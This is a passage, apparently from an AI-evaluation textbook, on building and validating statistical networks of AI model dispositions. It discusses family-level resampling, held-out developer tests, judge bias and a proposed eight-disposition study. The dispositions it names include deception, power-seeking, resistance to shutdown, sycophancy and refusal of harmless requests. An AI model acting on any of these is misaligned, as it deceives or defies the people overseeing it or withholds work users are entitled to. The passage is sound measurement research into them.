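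Researchers also need to report sample sizes when they compare networks. The standard regularised procedure draws fewer edges when the sample is smaller, so *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks* advises comparing the number of edges only between samples of roughly equal size. A network estimated from 90 open AI models would probably have more edges than one estimated from 30 proprietary models, even if the two groups had the same structure.

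### Resampling families

The bootstrap that Epskamp and colleagues built into bootnet draws single rows, so it treats three versions of one AI model as three independent cases. A family bootstrap draws whole families of related models instead. With 40 families, the program picks 40 at random with replacement and includes all of a family's AI models each time it picks that family. The rest of the procedure stays the same. An edge that depends on one family will vary widely across the resampled tables, because some omit that family and others contain it several times. The test of centrality must also drop whole families instead of single AI models.

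Relatedness among AI models can make the edges of a network much less precise. In a network of eight dispositions, 120 unrelated models would give each edge a standard error of 0.09. If the 120 models carry only as much information as 80 independent ones, the standard error rises to 0.12. If the link between two dispositions comes only from differences between 40 model families, it rises to 0.18.

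*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of AI models but resamples the models rather than the pairs, to account for each model appearing in many pairs. Resampling families extends this method from individual models to groups of related models.

The analyst has to know which AI models are related, but documentation is often incomplete. In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) compares the weights of models, even when they differ in size or architecture, and identifies several models on a public platform whose stated parents may be wrong. The method can compare 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters each for about $30, not counting download time. But it requires access to the weights, and it cannot detect a relation when distillation is the only link. It also missed the relation between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, which the developer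 made by cutting down the larger model and then training the result by distillation for a long time.

PhyloLM, a method by Yax and colleagues, compares AI models using only their output. It treats a prompt as a gene and the first four characters of the answer as a variant of that gene, then calculates a genetic distance between models. Ritch found that PhyloLM places models from the same laboratory closer together than those from different laboratories, even when they share no weights, because they behave alike. This grouping is an error in a family tree but useful in a map of behaviour. The finding suggests that analysts should also try resampling by developer, keeping each developer's models together, although the resulting intervals become unreliable when there are few developers.

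### Predicting developers left out of the estimation

Resampling shows how much an edge varies within the sample, but it doesn't test the network on new AI models. To do that, the analyst can leave out each developer's models in turn, estimate the network from the rest, and predict the scores of the models left out. Accurate predictions are evidence of replication, but similarity between the estimated networks is not, because they share most of their data and will look alike anyway.

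If each score has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the network's prediction for disposition i is

−Σ (K_ij / K_ii) × x_j,

where K is the inverse matrix behind the network, x_j is the AI model's score on disposition j, and the sum runs over all the other dispositions. For three traits that all correlate at 0.5, the prediction for each is a third of the sum of the other two.

Haslbeck and Waldorp (2017), in *How well do network models predict observations?*, recommend reporting how accurately each node can be predicted from the others. In a network of bereavement and depression among 515 people, the other nodes explained 55% of the variance in loneliness but only 13% of the variance in finding people unfriendly. These figures come from the same people used to estimate the network, so they may be too high for new respondents. Haslbeck and Waldorp advise using separate data to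 find out how well a network generalises.

One accuracy measure from psychology, 1 − var(error) / var(score), needs a small change when the network is tested on held-out developers. If the network's predictions are exactly one point too low for every AI model from one developer, the errors do not vary and the measure equals 1, a perfect result. Evaluators should replace var(error) with the average squared error, combining the errors from all developers before comparing them with the variance of the scores.

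A factor model can make the same predictions if K is calculated from the correlations it implies. *Relations between Networks, Regression, Partial Correlation, and the Latent Variable Model* proves that a single factor also produces a fully connected network, which makes the factor model the natural rival. An unregularised network has an unfair advantage on the data used to estimate it, because with eight dispositions it has 28 edges to adjust, while a one-factor model has eight loadings.

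Held-out data remove that advantage. Suppose a single factor fully explains the correlations among the eight dispositions, and every pair correlates at 0.54. If both models were fitted to a sample equivalent to 80 independent AI models, then by a rough calculation the factor model would explain nearly 48% of the variance in new scores and the network about 42%. The network would predict less accurately because it fits chance differences between edges. If a network does predict held-out data better than the factor model, it probably captures structure that the factor misses.

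This comparison cannot settle every question about causes. *Validity*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, shows that a model with two correlated factors can predict the same scores as a model with one general factor and two specific ones, so no amount of held-out data from the same tests would distinguish the two models.

### Different judges for different nodes

Averaging several judges' scores reduces the false edges that a judge's taste creates, but does not remove them. In the earlier example of a judge who prefers long, well-organised answers, two unrelated dispositions correlated at 0.20. Averaging the scores of two judges with unrelated tastes lowers this to 0.11. Scoring one disposition with the first judge and the other with the second lowers it to zero.

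To test an edge between sycophancy and deception, an evaluator can take the sycophancy scores from one judge and all the other scores from another, then swap the judges. If the edge disappears, it probably came from a judge's bias. The test is weaker if the judges have similar biases. If those biases correlate at 0.5, the false correlation falls only to 0.10, so human raters should also score a sample of the answers.

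Stanford AIMS Lab traces the general idea to Campbell and Fiske, who in 1959 proposed measuring several traits by several methods. Two judges' scores for the same disposition should correlate more strongly than one judge's scores for two different dispositions. Evaluators need to check this separately for each disposition. In the spillover study by Hunter and colleagues, the correlation between the two judges' scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 depending on the trait.

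### Testing a causal edge

Experiments are the one safeguard that is much easier to use with AI models than with people. If a map has an edge between sycophancy and power-seeking, researchers can raise sycophancy in one copy of an AI model and measure power-seeking, then do the reverse in another copy. They should alter the trait in at least two ways, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because different methods can have different side effects.

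The experiment also needs controls for changes that any training would cause. Hunter and colleagues trained three copies of each AI model on neutral examples for this purpose. A new study should do the same, discard runs that fail to change their target, and repeat the others to see how much the results vary.

If neither trait changes the other by more than ordinary drift, researchers should stop treating the edge as causal and use it only for prediction. A larger change is evidence that one trait influences the other, though a shared internal disposition could also produce it.

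### A study of eight dispositions

A compact study could combine these safeguards. Its eight nodes might be sycophancy, deception, power-seeking, resistance to shutdown, compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless requests, taking forbidden shortcuts, and overconfidence.

The researchers register three expected edges in advance. Two should be positive, between sycophancy and deception and between sycophancy and power-seeking. The third should be negative, between compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones, because AI models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. This trade-off is well supported, so if the third edge does not appear, something is probably wrong with the scores or the sample.

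**Sample.** The researchers test 120 AI models, three from each of 40 families, made by 20 developers. It should be possible to find 40 families, since Zierahn and colleagues tested 49. If the product of two traits' correlations within families is 0.25, as assumed earlier, the sample gives as much information as 120 / 1.5 = 80 independent AI models. The earlier example had 192 AI models in 24 families but was equivalent to only 70 independent ones, so adding families helps more than adding versions.

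With 80 independent AI models, the standard error of an edge in a network of 8 dispositions is 1/√(80 − 6 − 3), or 0.12. For 37 dispositions it would be 1/√(80 − 35 − 3), or 0.15. The larger network also has far more edges to test, so after a standard correction for multiple tests, an edge must reach about 0.54 to be significant, compared with about 0.35 in the smaller network.

The edges in the large network are also likely to be weaker. If every pair of dispositions had Petrova and Burden's average correlation of 0.54, each edge would be 0.13 in a network of eight dispositions and 0.03 in a network of 37. An 80% chance of detecting one of these edges in a single test would take about 490 independent AI models with eight dispositions and more than 10,000 with 37. This study has too few models even for the smaller network, so it can only look for edges that stand out from a general factor.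 It has an 80% chance of detecting a single edge of 0.32.

The researchers test each AI model on 30 scenarios per disposition, five times each, for a total of 1,200 conversations per model. They run all the tests within one month, so the table has no gaps caused by release dates. Two judges from different companies score every conversation, and people score a sample.

The researchers average the two judges' scores and estimate an unregularised network. They add a measure of general capability as a ninth column, which barely changes the standard error. They calculate intervals by resampling model families, calculate Bayes factors with one AI model per family, and use the judge-swapping test on the three expected edges. They do not rank the dispositions by centrality.

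The researchers test replication in two ways. First, they leave out each of the 20 developers in turn and compare the network's predictions with those of factor models with one, two and three factors. Then, a year later, they test 45 new AI models from 15 new families. This sample gives about as much information as 30 independent AI models, which is too little to expect every edge to be significant again, so they check only the signs. If the three expected edges each have a true size of 0.35, all three will have the right sign about 87% of the time. If none of them exists, all three will still have the right sign by chance about 12% of the time.

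The network fails if it predicts models from held-out developers no better than the best factor model does, because its extra edges have then not improved the predictions. The three hypotheses are rejected together if any of the edges has the wrong sign a year later. The researchers register both rules before they start, so they cannot decide afterwards that a general resemblance between the two networks is enough.

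In the experiment, the researchers alter each of the eight dispositions in three AI models from different developers, using two methods, and run each combination three times. This takes 144 training runs, plus nine with neutral examples, which is fewer than Hunter and colleagues did.

### Costs and objections

The main sample would require 144,000 conversations, compared with about 21,700 in Petrova and Burden's study. If a conversation costs five cents on average and a judge's score costs one cent, the total is about $10,000. Writing 240 realistic scenarios and arranging access to 120 AI models would probably cost more than that in staff time.

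Reaching 40 families also means including many small or old AI models, whose dispositions may not have the same structure as those of the most capable models. Including them makes the estimates of the edges more precise but changes the population that the map describes. For an evaluator who cares only about the most capable models, there may be too few independent ones to estimate a network.

Using only eight nodes also has a drawback. *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks* recommends fewer nodes when the sample is small, but warns that the network may then fail to control for a relevant variable. For example, an edge between sycophancy and deception could come from a ninth disposition that nobody measured.

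Some researchers would do without a network. Petrova and Burden suggest that future evaluations could use a few well-chosen behaviours to estimate general alignment. The single component that Plisiecki and colleagues found across 45 questionnaires also suggests that a few scores could summarise many. Even *Network psychometrics in practice*, a guide to using networks, accepts that a conventional method may be more efficient when the aim is to find one good predictor among a few variables.

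This objection is largely right for now. A factor model needs less data, and no one has shown that a network of AI dispositions would predict better. The network should be used only if it predicts better on models from developers left out of the fitting. A reasonable compromise is to estimate the factors first and then look for a few edges among the associations they leave unexplained.

Direct experiments are an even stronger alternative for developers. A developer can run all eight tests on each altered copy, so one training run is enough to measure how changing one disposition affects the other seven. Developers therefore gain little from using a network to choose which pairs to test.

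Outside evaluators usually can't retrain a proprietary AI model, and they often want to know how released AI models differ, which an experiment on altered copies doesn't show. They need scores from many released AI models, though plain correlations may be enough for a quick screening test.
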